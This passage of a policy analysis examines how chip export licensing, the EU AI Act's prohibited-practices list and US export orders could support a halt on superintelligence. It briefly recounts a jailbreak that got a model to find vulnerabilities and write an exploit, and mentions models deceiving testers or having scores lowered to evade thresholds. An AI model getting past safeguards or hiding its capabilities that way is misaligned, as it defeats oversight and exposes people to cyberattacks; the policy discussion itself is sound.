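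A legislature that wanted license conditions could keep the ten topics California requires safety frameworks to cover and add two rules. An authority would set minimum standards for thresholds and safeguards, and it would have to approve the developer's framework before a large training run began. The developer could still use its expertise to propose its own tests, but the run could not start if officials found the proposal too weak.

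## Chip export licensing compared with licensing of compute

Under US law, anyone who wants to send advanced AI chips to certain countries or buyers must first get a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so some companies already have to wait for official approval before they can obtain the hardware they need to train a frontier model. BIS can refuse the application, attach conditions to a license, and later suspend or revoke it, so an export license has all four marks of a real license. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders–Casar bill. No other US authority routinely licenses an input to frontier AI.

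A halt would require licensing computing power itself, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. BIS mostly licenses shipments, but in January 2025 it came close to licensing AI chips worldwide, and since November 19, 2026 an exporter may need a license because of the customers a data center serves.

### Which chips need a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022, and revised them a year later. They rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

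TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Nvidia's H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,840 (990 × 16). It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so the rating stays the same. A chipmaker therefore can't lower a chip's rating by quoting its speed in another number format.

Since the 2023 revision, the main control has covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's rating. It also covers some weaker chips with high performance for their area, because a buyer could combine several of them.

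Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A chip can thus need a license from Washington to travel from Taiwan to a third country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 exporters have also needed a license to supply a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau, or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company takes delivery somewhere else.

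### How BIS decides on sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) starts most chip export license applications involving China with a presumption of denial, so it expects to refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this for one class of chips on January 15, 2026. BIS and other agencies now review applications case by case when the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which processes about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, qualifies. The presumption of denial remains for more powerful chips, and for any controlled chip going to a Chinese-owned company outside China.

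To get the easier review, the exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment

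The exporter must also list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Customer screening and user lists would be just as useful to a regulator enforcing a halt. The volume limit would be less useful, because China's allowance grows as American companies buy more chips, and a halt would need a fixed limit in both countries.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports, from House committee records, that BIS approved these sales of Nvidia and AMD chips under the new policy from December 2025 through May 2026. The committee highlighted four Chinese companies, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). If each chip were as fast as an H100 and all of them worked together at 40% of that speed, they could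 perform 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*, in about 33 days. Buyers are unlikely to put all the chips in one cluster, but the licensing conditions do not limit what a buyer may train.

Few of these chips had arrived by the summer. The records list them as "Approved, not shipped," and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). China was also approving imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first deliveries had gone to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licenses, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China,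 according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

How strictly a licensing office acts also depends on the people who run it. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). A regulator enforcing a halt would come under similar pressure from much larger interests. ControlAI's proposed bipartisan commission would have some protection from this pressure that BIS lacks.

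BIS can at least change its rules quickly, because Congress exempted export rules from the usual notice and comment period. The January rule therefore took effect on the day it was published. A compute regulator with the same exemption could lower a threshold within days of learning that a new training method had made it too high, and could raise one just as quickly.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the Biden administration's last full week, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted destinations and small orders. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, buyers and countries that accepted security measures would get large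 clusters of chips and the most advanced American models.

The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could receive chips in those countries with few limits. Exports to China, Russia and other embargoed countries stayed blocked. All other countries, including Poland, India and Israel, faced intermediate restrictions.

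For each country in the middle group, BIS would license chips with a combined TPP of up to about 790 million for 2025 to 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s, and then refuse further applications. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count toward this cap.

A company could build beyond the cap if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted it as a "validated end user" after checking its ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and staff, among other things. Large cloud companies from the allied group could apply for a universal version that covered many countries. Its conditions, according to the regulations as republished by CustomsMobile, included a rule that an allied company could not place more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group. Holders also had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries under the authorization. BIS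 could have used those notices to start a record of where the biggest cloud companies kept their chips abroad.

The rule would also have required developers to get a license before exporting the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless an exception for allied companies applied. Models with published weights were exempt. BIS had a good reason to add this control, since a company that can't buy 50,000 chips gains almost as much by obtaining the weights of a model that someone else trained on 50,000 chips.

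This also affected cloud companies. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that a provider could be liable for aiding a violation if a customer trained a controlled model on its chips and then exported the weights without a license. It advised providers to ask customers about their plans. Providers would therefore have had to learn something about what their customers were training, which existing chip licenses rarely require.

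The caps, however, were far too high for a halt. A country that used its whole allocation in one cluster, running the chips at 40% of their top speed, could have reached California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 58 days and MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 in 14 hours. Developers in the United States could have trained any model they liked. BIS would have gained some control over where the largest training runs took place, but no power to prevent them.

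Even this much never took effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the change partly to protests from industry and allied governments. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although people often call the announcement a rescission. In August 2026 CustomsMobile's copy still contained the 25% limit. In November 2026 BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, but kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips.

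### Data centers that serve Chinese companies

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule left exporters unsure whether an older requirement still applied, the license for exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, BIS said that this requirement had been in force all along. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the preceding year as an open door and reports that nobody knows how many chips were shipped in that time. The guidance included no measures to recover those chips. Holland & Knight (2026) note that "bona fide" data center operators could keep using the chips they had, and that BIS did not define the term.

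A Chinese company could also rent chips from a data center in another country instead of buying them. The rule of November 19, 2026 is meant to prevent this. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 758 H100s) to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country.

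Suppose a data center in Malaysia bought 5,000 H100s for local customers and now wants to rent 800 of them to a Chinese AI company. The 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, which is above the licensing threshold, so the operator needs a license for the change in use even though no chip will move. Renting out 700 would keep it below the threshold. Splitting the 800 between two sites would not avoid the requirement if the sites were networked to work as one, because BIS counts linked data centers together.

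Operators that already supplied this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions." The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there can qualify for an exclusion, but the exporter must report the transaction.

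The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It calls the hardware "super intelligence" chips, but the rule does not restrict the development of superintelligence.

Still, this is the closest an American rule in force has come to a compute license. BIS measures the computing power available to a customer, counting linked sites together, and expects the operator to know who the customer is, but only for customers from a short list of countries.

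### A license for the facility

A facility above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s, would need ControlAI's compute license whatever its customers' nationality. Running at 40% of their top speed, 100 H100s would take about 290 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would take almost eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, where ControlAI's training license begins, so a developer could hardly get there with one unlicensed facility.

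MIRI's draft agreement covers far smaller clusters, starting at just over 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share fast connections or work together on a task. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit, as would a single large rack of Nvidia's newer chips.

| Rule or plan | Threshold in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% of top speed | Where it applies |
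|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 16 | About 5 years | Every cluster in a member country |
| ControlAI's compute license | About 100 | About 290 days | Cloud providers and data centers in a country that adopts it |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | About 758 | About 38 days | Computing power for companies from China and other embargoed countries |

These times depend on how the developer trains. Scher and colleagues assume training with 8-bit numbers at 50% of the chips' top speed, which cuts the time to two years for 16 H100s and about 117 days for 100. ControlAI's brief does not specify a number format for its threshold, and with 8-bit numbers, 50 H100s would already reach 10^17 operations per second. A regulator could remove the ambiguity by using BIS's TPP measure.

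ControlAI could also borrow the rule on linked sites, which its brief lacks. Ten data centers with 90 H100s each would all fall below the brief's threshold, but together they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 32 days. Operators don't always know that a customer is combining their chips with another operator's, so a regulator would have to compare customer lists from different companies.

### Where the export rules stop

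How export rules treat the example run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which needs about 3,800 H100s for three months, depends heavily on the buyer. If a Chinese company rents the chips in Malaysia, it gets about five times the computing power at which the November rule requires a license. An American company that builds the same cluster in Malaysia may qualify for the exclusion, in which case the exporter files a report. If the American company builds it in Texas, nobody exports anything, so BIS has no role.

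The planned model could be equally dangerous in all three cases. BIS officials decide mainly based on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the risk of military use, and an export application doesn't describe the training run. ControlAI's compute license would apply in all three places if both countries adopted it, and a regulator would then review the run itself under the training license. MIRI's draft would require the cluster to be in a monitored facility, and the run would be illegal even there.

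BIS also loses track of chips after a sale. Its rules still cover an owner abroad who resells the chips or starts renting them to a Chinese company, but the owner has to know this and apply for a license. The agency has no general register of where AI chips are, and domestic buyers don't have to report theirs.

Under MIRI's draft, each government would have 120 days to create a register of the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every covered cluster, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, since someone could repair them.

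Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could find compute clusters using the sales records of chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD and of server companies such as Dell and Supermicro. They think authorities could find every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days. Finding the smallest covered clusters might take two years. This schedule assumes that governments prepare beforehand and that both superpowers want it to work.

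### Smuggling and location checks

Smuggling makes old sales records less reliable. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but they give no source for the estimate, and the range is too wide to show much more than that the trade is large. Even 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours if one developer had them all. But the chips are probably scattered among many owners, which makes them less useful for a single training run and harder to find.

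The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed allowing controlled chips to be exported only if they had a mechanism for verifying their location. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a buyer had diverted chips or tampered with them.

A server at a known position can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,500 kilometers. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the rough or precise location of computing hardware among the facts that inspectors can verify now or in the near future.

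However, Scher and colleagues note that current chips lack tracking firmware, that owners could refuse to install an update, and that a determined government could probably defeat the security of today's hardware. They expect chip features that can withstand a capable state to take another two to five years to develop. A location check would also not show officials what a chip is computing. It would work best against ordinary smugglers, and if the duty applied only to exports, it would not cover domestic clusters, such as those in Texas.

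### A national lead or a shared halt

Many people who want a halt are uneasy about relying on export controls, because the United States uses them to stay ahead of China. The January rule refers to "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority." If one government tries to keep the other behind, the other has good reason to treat a request for its chip inventory as espionage. Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, over which BIS has no authority. By August, James was saying that Chinese-made chips had already cornered the domestic market. Every such chip weakens American leverage and makes a halt depend more on inspections of Chinese factories, which only Beijing can allow.

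A defender of the controls could argue that slower access to chips might keep Chinese companies from catching up within six months of an American pause. This argument holds only if the United States would use the extra months to pause, and at present it uses them to build more capable models.

Export controls could serve a different purpose, since officials already know how to rate chips, trace owners, screen customers and add up linked data centers. MIRI's draft would reuse the controls almost unchanged but base them on membership. Governments would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else. Countries would then have a strong reason to join, because they could get chips legally only by accepting inspections. *Keep the Future Human* also relies on the reach of American chip rules. It would first apply its limits to any company using US-made chips, then add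 a licensing system in US law.

In March 2026, Sanders introduced a version of this idea in the U.S. Senate as the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety and several other subjects. It would also require the Commerce Department to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers or large-scale AI work in countries without comparable laws. A country's access to the hardware would therefore depend on its laws rather than on whether it was an ally or a rival.

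The bill's conditions are too broad to work well as an incentive for other countries to pass similar laws. Those laws would also have to share AI's economic gains with workers, give communities a veto over data centers and create union jobs. Few governments could meet all these conditions, so the bill might come close to a general export ban. A narrower condition, such as requiring a licensing system for training runs above a common threshold, would give other countries a realistic way to qualify.

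The export licensing system could therefore be used for a shared halt, but its records would not be enough. BIS knows most about the chips American companies export, whereas Beijing would first want to know about the chips in American data centers. Without waiting for a treaty or China's consent, Congress could require every domestic facility above 10^17 FLOP/s to register its hardware and largest customers. Because such a law would bind American companies first, it would be harder to dismiss as another attempt to hold China back.

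## The EU list of prohibited practices as a model for banning superintelligence

A licensing authority can approve a dangerous model by mistake, so a halt on superintelligence would also need a prohibition. The closest law now in force is Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans ten AI practices throughout the Union. Superintelligence is not on the list, but the EU added two entries this year, and they show how it adopts and words such a ban.

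### How Article 5 works

Article 5 lists specific prohibited practices and has no general clause against dangerous AI, so a practice that is not on the list is lawful unless another rule forbids it. Most entries prohibit placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service or using it.

The first entry concerns manipulation. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, it applies to a system that:

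- uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones
- has the aim or effect of distorting people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken
- causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

A regulator has to prove all four conditions. A chatbot that persuaded lonely users to hand over their savings would probably qualify, but one that persuaded them to buy a more expensive brand of coffee would not, because the harm is too small. The distortion of users' behaviour counts even if the company did not intend it, and the regulator can act before anyone has lost money.

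The much shorter entry on facial recognition covers systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or security cameras. It has no harm condition, so a regulator only has to show what the system does. Because the scraping must be untargeted, a police force that collects photographs of one suspect falls outside the entry.

Neither entry would stop anyone from building a superintelligence. A superintelligence that manipulated people into harmful decisions would violate the first, but so would a much simpler program that did the same.

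The entry on live biometric identification by police in public places has exceptions that work like a license. Where national law allows it, police may use it to look for a kidnapping victim, for example, but only with prior authorization from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. A ban on superintelligence could similarly allow closely supervised safety research with prior authorization, much as MIRI's technical body could approve specialized training runs. Borrowing the emergency rule would be a mistake, because it might be impossible to delete the results after a refusal.

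Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The higher figure applies to large companies, so by Christoph's estimate of Alphabet's turnover, its maximum fine would exceed €21 billion. But Article 99(6) applies the lower figure to small and medium-sized companies. A laboratory with 200 employees, rich investors and no sales could therefore face a fine close to zero, even if it had built the most capable model in the world. Member states may add criminal penalties.

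### How the list grew

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the original eight prohibitions did not apply until February 2, 2025. Authorities began enforcing them only on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office is responsible for systems built on a model from the same company, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems.

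The two new entries came much faster, as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant mainly to simplify the Act and delay some of its duties. The Commission's proposal of November 19, 2025 did not change Article 5. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that in March 2026 members of Parliament asked for a ban on "nudifier" systems, which create or alter sexually explicit or intimate images of real people. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political agreement on May 7, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). By then the package also covered AI that generates child sexual abuse material.

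According to the law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), Parliament held its final vote on June 16 and the Council on June 29, and the law was published on July 24. It entered into force three days later, and the new bans have applied since December 2, 2026. The process took about nine months from Parliament's request to a binding ban.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars companies from marketing such a system in two cases. The first is when producing the illegal material is the system's intended purpose. The second is when the system's design or capabilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. This is more qualified than the "outright ban" that Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through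 Parliament, described in the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

An image generator built for advertising agencies could become illegal because of what its users can easily make it do. This is the closest Article 5 comes to banning a capability. But a recital says the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. That is sensible for nude images, because the same ability is useful in medicine and art, and the harm comes from particular pictures.

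When the ban on nudification apps took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is far too short to judge enforcement, and the operators of small websites are probably harder to reach than a handful of AI companies. But anyone can check whether a website is online, whereas outsiders usually cannot see a model that a company uses in-house.

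The Commission must assess once a year whether the list needs changing and send its findings to Parliament and the Council, under the European Commission's *Article 112*. This year's report was out by early June, according to *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a Portuguese government notice. The Commission can change the Act's compute thresholds by delegated act, but it has no such power over the list in Article 5, so Parliament and the Council must both agree to every new entry.

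### A hypothetical entry on superintelligence

Suppose the legislators wanted to add superintelligence and kept to the usual style. The entry might prohibit:

> marketing, putting into service or using any AI system that surpasses humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks

Suppose the developer from the earlier examples, which trains its model from March 1 to the end of May, produces a superintelligence. The company does nothing illegal in those three months, because the ban does not cover development, and the Act's exclusion for research before release supports the same conclusion. The superintelligence therefore already exists when the company's engineers start using it on June 1. If they work in Dublin, the company probably breaks the ban that day, but if they all work in San Francisco, it may never break it.

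To make an entry on superintelligence cover training, legislators would have to do more than add the word "development". They would also have to lift the research exclusion for that entry, since otherwise the Act would not apply to the training run, and mention models, because Article 5 refers only to AI systems and a training run produces a model.

Superintelligence itself is harder to fit into the list. Most existing entries concern something a system does or something people do with it, such as collecting facial images or inferring people's emotions at work. Superintelligence is an ability, which a system has even when nobody is using it.

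The wording of the nudification ban offers a partial solution, since it covers what a system could foreseeably do. But a provider can comply by installing adequate safeguards. According to a recital in the European Union's amending regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. An inspector can test safeguards against nude images by entering a few hundred requests and looking at the results. For a superintelligence, state-of-the-art safeguards might be far too weak, and testing them could be dangerous. A rule that excused well-guarded systems would also be a license condition, like ControlAI's rule on safety cases, rather than a prohibition.

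### The definitions tested on three systems

Any such entry also needs a definition of superintelligence, and advocates of a halt do not agree on one. The bill's main definition covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only equals human performance therefore counts as superintelligence.

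A second definition in the bill covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government." "Undermining" is broad enough that a prosecutor could argue that a model capable of running a large propaganda campaign meets this definition, even though it sounds much stricter than the first.

ControlAI would prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks. MIRI's draft sets the highest threshold, defining superintelligence as AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

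Three example systems help compare these rules: a current frontier model; a system that proves theorems better than any mathematician but can do nothing else; and an AI that writes training code and grades answers for its successor but is unremarkable at other work.

| Rule | Current frontier model | Superhuman mathematics system | AI that helps train its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar: human-level performance across a broad range | Arguable | Lawful | Lawful |
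| Their bill's precursor traits | Banned, on Reason's reading | Banned if it could greatly speed up AI research | Probably banned |
| ControlAI: no superintelligence | Arguable | Lawful | Lawful |
| ControlAI: no AIs improving AIs | May not do this work | May not do this work | Banned |
| MIRI's definition | Probably lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

Whether a frontier model meets the bill's main definition depends on which humans a court compares it with. The best models already write code and solve mathematical problems better than most adults. A prosecutor would stress this, while a defense lawyer would compare the model with the leading specialist in each field and list the jobs it still does badly. The sponsors' summary does not specify which comparison to use, or how many tasks make a "broad range."

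Legislators could use a set of tests with a threshold score to decide which models the ban covers. But companies would then know what score to stay under, and they could lower a model's results without making it less capable.

None of the definitions of superintelligence covers the mathematics system, which is the right result for a halt meant to spare narrow AI. The precursor traits might still cover it. A system that discovers faster algorithms might discover one that makes training much cheaper, and it could then count as accelerating AI research. The bill's main definition might also apply if the developer built the system as a general-purpose model and hid its other skills behind a mathematical interface, because someone could easily restore them.

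No definition of superintelligence covers the third system, although AI that builds better AI is what many advocates fear most. ControlAI's rule against AIs improving AIs does cover it. Read literally, the rule also covers a hospital that uses a large model to label scans for training a small diagnostic one. ControlAI says the rule applies "particularly" to systems that humans did not write directly, but this hardly narrows it, because nearly every modern model gets its behavior from training.

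Even so, this rule would fit Article 5 better than the others because it concerns an activity. Legislators could prohibit the use of an AI system to design, train or improve a general-purpose model above a certain amount of compute, which would exempt the hospital. Article 5 already covers use, which does not depend on a public release. The company's own logs would contain evidence. Under the European Union's amending regulation, AI Office inspectors can enter the EU premises of companies the office supervises and copy their records.

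Casar's planned "skinny bill" targets much the same activity. The difficult part would be deciding how much AI help to prohibit. Engineers at leading AI companies already use models to write code, so a strict ban would disrupt their daily work, while a loose one might let a model do nearly all the research as long as a person approved it. The research exclusion and the Act's limited reach abroad would also need to change for this ban.

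### The lawyer's objection

Lawyers have a more basic objection to any ban that a company breaks only by producing a particular result, because the authorities would have to prove that a system is a superintelligence, and nobody can test a system that does not exist yet.

In February, the developer in the example can sincerely say that it expects to build a useful assistant. By the time anyone can prove otherwise, the ban will have failed, and if the advocates of a halt are right about the danger, the developer might never be tried. Nuclear regulators control uranium and the centrifuges that enrich it, rather than waiting for a finished bomb.

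Fairness is also a concern, because criminal law normally requires that people can tell in advance whether an act is illegal. A court could reasonably hesitate to imprison an engineer for 20 years for crossing a line that experts cannot agree on.

The objection is strong but not decisive. Homicide law is also defined by a result, and it deters people before anyone dies. Company directors who faced prison might stop well before building a prohibited system. But deterrence works badly on people who are confident that their system will be safe, or who expect a rival to build one first.

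According to Sanders and Casar, the bill's penalties also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, so prosecutors could act before any dangerous system exists. Evidence of an attempt could include budgets, research plans and public announcements. Companies would presumably stop announcing such plans once prosecutors could use the announcements against them, and investigators would then need internal documents or whistleblowers.

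### Replies to the objection

Precursor traits are meant to allow action while a system is still manageable. An inspector can test whether a model deceives people or helps design a weapon without waiting for it to outperform humanity. Legislators could raise the threshold for each trait to spare current products, but every increase would reduce the warning time. A fixed list may also miss the ability that turns out to matter, and a model that deceives people might deceive its testers.

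Compute ceilings largely avoid the problem of proof, because a prosecutor has to prove only how much compute a training run used, although the ceiling goes out of date as methods improve. A ceiling could also serve as a presumption, like the one the AI Act already uses for systemic risk. The law would assume that any run above the ceiling might produce a superintelligence unless the developer showed otherwise. This could work for administrative fines, but courts would be much warier of it in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove guilt.

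Strict liability means punishing an act without proof that anyone intended it or was careless. A company could no longer defend itself by saying that its model's abilities were a surprise. The Sanders–Casar bill does not go this far, since Reason reports that its criminal penalties cover intentional and reckless violations. Strict liability would encourage companies to stay well below the legal threshold, because they would be liable even if they crossed it by mistake. But the authorities would still have to wait until a superintelligence existed before they could prove that someone had built one.

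The nudification ban's test of what is "reasonably foreseeable" could apply to a training run as well as to a finished product. An entry on the EU list could prohibit training a model when superintelligence is a reasonably foreseeable result of the planned run. Before training starts, officials could decide whether the prohibition applies, based on the amount of compute, the training methods and the company's own forecasts. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already have to make such forecasts.

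Experts would disagree about what was foreseeable, and a company with good lawyers could find several to testify in its favor, so a foreseeability test would be a poor substitute for a ceiling on the size of training runs. It would be more useful for runs below the ceiling, where it could cover a developer that had found a far more efficient method and planned to use it.

### Whether anyone has proposed it

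No EU institution appears to have formally proposed adding superintelligence to Article 5. The Commission's draft of the Omnibus did not change the list, and the new prohibitions in the final law concern only sexual material.

ControlAI, MIRI and the sponsors of the US bill have all drafted separate instruments instead. This is understandable, because legislators would have to change much else in the Act to make an entry on the list of prohibited practices effective.

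The Omnibus shows that Parliament can attach a new ban to a bill on another subject and have it in force within a year. A member who wanted to ban superintelligence could try the same with the next amendment to the Act. But legislators justified the nudification ban by citing systems already in widespread use and the people those systems had harmed. To ban superintelligence in time, they would have to agree before it existed, when they could not yet cite any harm from it.

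## Orders to withdraw or suspend a model

A prosecution under any of these bans could take years, so a halt also needs an authority that can stop a particular model quickly. Two existing powers come close to this. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export order, and the company shut off its two newest models within hours. Since August 2, 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask a company to withdraw or recall a model.

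### The June order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes its main demand. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

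Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to obey the order, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented one of Anthropic's customers. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

### The reasons for the order

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak," a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Using it, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, by the administration's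 account, Amazon raised the concern and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed no special capability. When the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the far weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the government has published no evidence against it. The government's worry was still understandable. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities.

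### How the government lifted it

The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick issued a new letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day. By Spencer Fane's count, the models had been offline for 18 days.

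Lutnick set no public conditions for lifting the order, so outsiders know what Anthropic did but not exactly what the government demanded. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Government researchers tested the safeguards, and Anthropic made several promises:

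- to give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security
- to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work toward a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

In the June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved organizations "at any time." *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

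Anthropic changed the screening around Fable 5, but the underlying model remained as capable as before. Better screening of users' requests may be enough when the danger is a user with bad intentions, but it would do little to help if officials wanted a halt because they feared that the model itself would escape human control.

### A license requirement for one company

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Most export rules apply to everyone who handles a listed item, but BIS uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a license for specified exports or transfers, even if the published rules did not require one. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that can delay ordinary regulations.

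According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter had two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation also allows such letters if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in a country such as China or Russia. The letter could apply to people inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export."

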